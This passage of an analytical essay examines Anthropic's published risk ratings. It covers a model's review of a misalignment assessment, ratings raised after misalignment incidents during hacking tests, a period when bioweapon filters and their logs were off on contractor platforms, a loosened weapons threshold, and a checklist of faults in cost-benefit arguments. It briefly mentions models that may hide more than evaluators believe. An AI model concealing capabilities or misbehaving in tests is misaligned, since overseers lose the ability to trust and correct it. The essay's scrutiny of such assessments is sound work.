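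Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages and code and had it review the August assessment of misalignment. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports." Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair but, for lack of time, published the assessment without fully addressing it. Mythos 5 could check the text against records that outsiders never saw, though a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer.

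### How stable the ratings were

In February, three of Anthropic's four ratings were some form of "very low." By August none of them was.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low" after the incidents during hacking tests. According to the review by Mythos 5, senior staff had argued both for and against the change. Less than four weeks after the report came out, Anthropic disclosed a fourth such incident. Anthropic also raised its rating for automated research to "low" and expressed less confidence in that rating.

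The rating for known kinds of biological and chemical weapons changed for a more worrying reason. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. Nobody noticed the gap because the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logs that reviewers would have checked.

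When Anthropic searched this traffic, an automated check flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from people it had asked to attack the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did little harm. But Anthropic published its February rating while the gap was open, without considering those platforms as a source of risk. It has since changed that rating to "low," and it says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist.

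Anthropic has corrected one of its first four ratings because of a fact that was already true when it published them. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they suggest that a 1 percent chance of a flawed argument may be too low an estimate.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for new weapons. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers models that can substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its current models may give attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. There is a reasonable case for the change, since almost any capable model helps a little with almost any technical task. Still, thezvi argues that a company should need much stronger reasons to loosen a threshold when one of its own models is about to cross it. Anyone comparing ratings from two reports should first check whether the definitions changed.

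### A checklist

| Fault | Sign | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal baseline for risks, total baseline for benefits | Risks are "beyond other models," while benefits cover the whole company or all of AI | Measure both against the same world without the option |
| Missing middle options | The only choices are to release or withhold, or to stay at the frontier or leave it | Add vetted access and a three-month delay |
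| Verbal ratings with no numbers | "Low" appears with no range or period | Ask two of the authors separately what number they meant |
| No allowance for error in the argument | The final risk equals the main argument's own estimate | Add a 5 percent chance that the argument fails |
| Precise results from guessed inputs | The result has more digits than the weakest input supports | Recalculate with both ends of each guessed range |
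| No result that would have changed the decision | The conclusion stays the same when the ratings change | Ask for the break-even probability, and what evidence would have put the risk above it |

A reviewer with little time should start with the first two, because correcting them can reverse the result even if every probability is right. For example, if a release adds an expected loss of $12 billion and the new model is worth only $9 billion more to users than its best rival, the release isn't worthwhile. It would look excellent if the analyst instead counted the $183 billion that all generative AI is worth.

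Anthropic's two determinations have some of these faults. They compare continuing at the frontier with giving up that position, and leave out options such as training more slowly or keeping the next model internal for longer. The overall ratings have no numbers, and Anthropic did not say how high a rating would have to be for its work to fail the test. It reached the same conclusion after several ratings had risen. This could mean that the benefits are far larger than the risks, or that the ratings play no part in the decision.

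They do better on other points. Anthropic reports absolute as well as marginal risk, so the baselines are only partly mismatched. It counts the risks of its models but the benefits of the company's place at the frontier. It avoids false precision, and it lists four limitations of its misalignment assessment, including the chance that models can hide more than it believes they can. It also raised the rating to allow for uncertainty.

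### Does a formal analysis help a conflicted developer?

A developer that wants to release a model can produce a formal analysis that favours release without making a single dishonest entry. In the worked example, vetted access is the best option when *p* is 0.4 percent. If the developer halves three of the factors behind that estimate, keeping each within the range that experts consider plausible, *p* falls to 0.05 percent and general release becomes the best option. The resulting table still looks impartial to readers. Some critics would therefore prefer a plain statement that the company thinks the risk is worth taking, because it would at least remind readers that this is the company's opinion.

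The incentive to do this is very large. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November public share sale, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A 1 percent change in that valuation is $15 billion, as much as general release was worth to the whole world in the base case of the worked example. The day before the sale, a statement with more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, criticised the company's risk-taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the *AISN* newsletter, led the statement.

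Defenders of formal analysis reply that a developer with a conflict of interest will make the trade-off anyway, and that outsiders find it harder to challenge a trade-off that nobody has written down. Anthropic's reports support this argument, because critics could object to the numbers in them more specifically than anyone can object to "very low" or to a list of good works with no values attached. METR could show what was wrong with the survey because its lowest answer was defined as a chance below 50 percent. thezvi could object that a 1 to 10 percent chance of an attempt seems low for a large state, and that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps.

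The reply is the stronger argument, but only if outsiders can see the inputs and change them. A developer that publishes only the result gains authority from a calculation outsiders can't scrutinize. Publishing the spreadsheet, with a reason for each range, would let critics enter their own *p* and see how the result changes. It would also help if someone with no stake in the release estimated *p*, and if outside reviewers could publish without the developer's permission.

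Anthropic says in a footnote to the February report that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage when deciding which threats to prioritise. It could begin with those estimates. Even very rough figures would show readers how much benefit the company thinks it needs to justify the risk.
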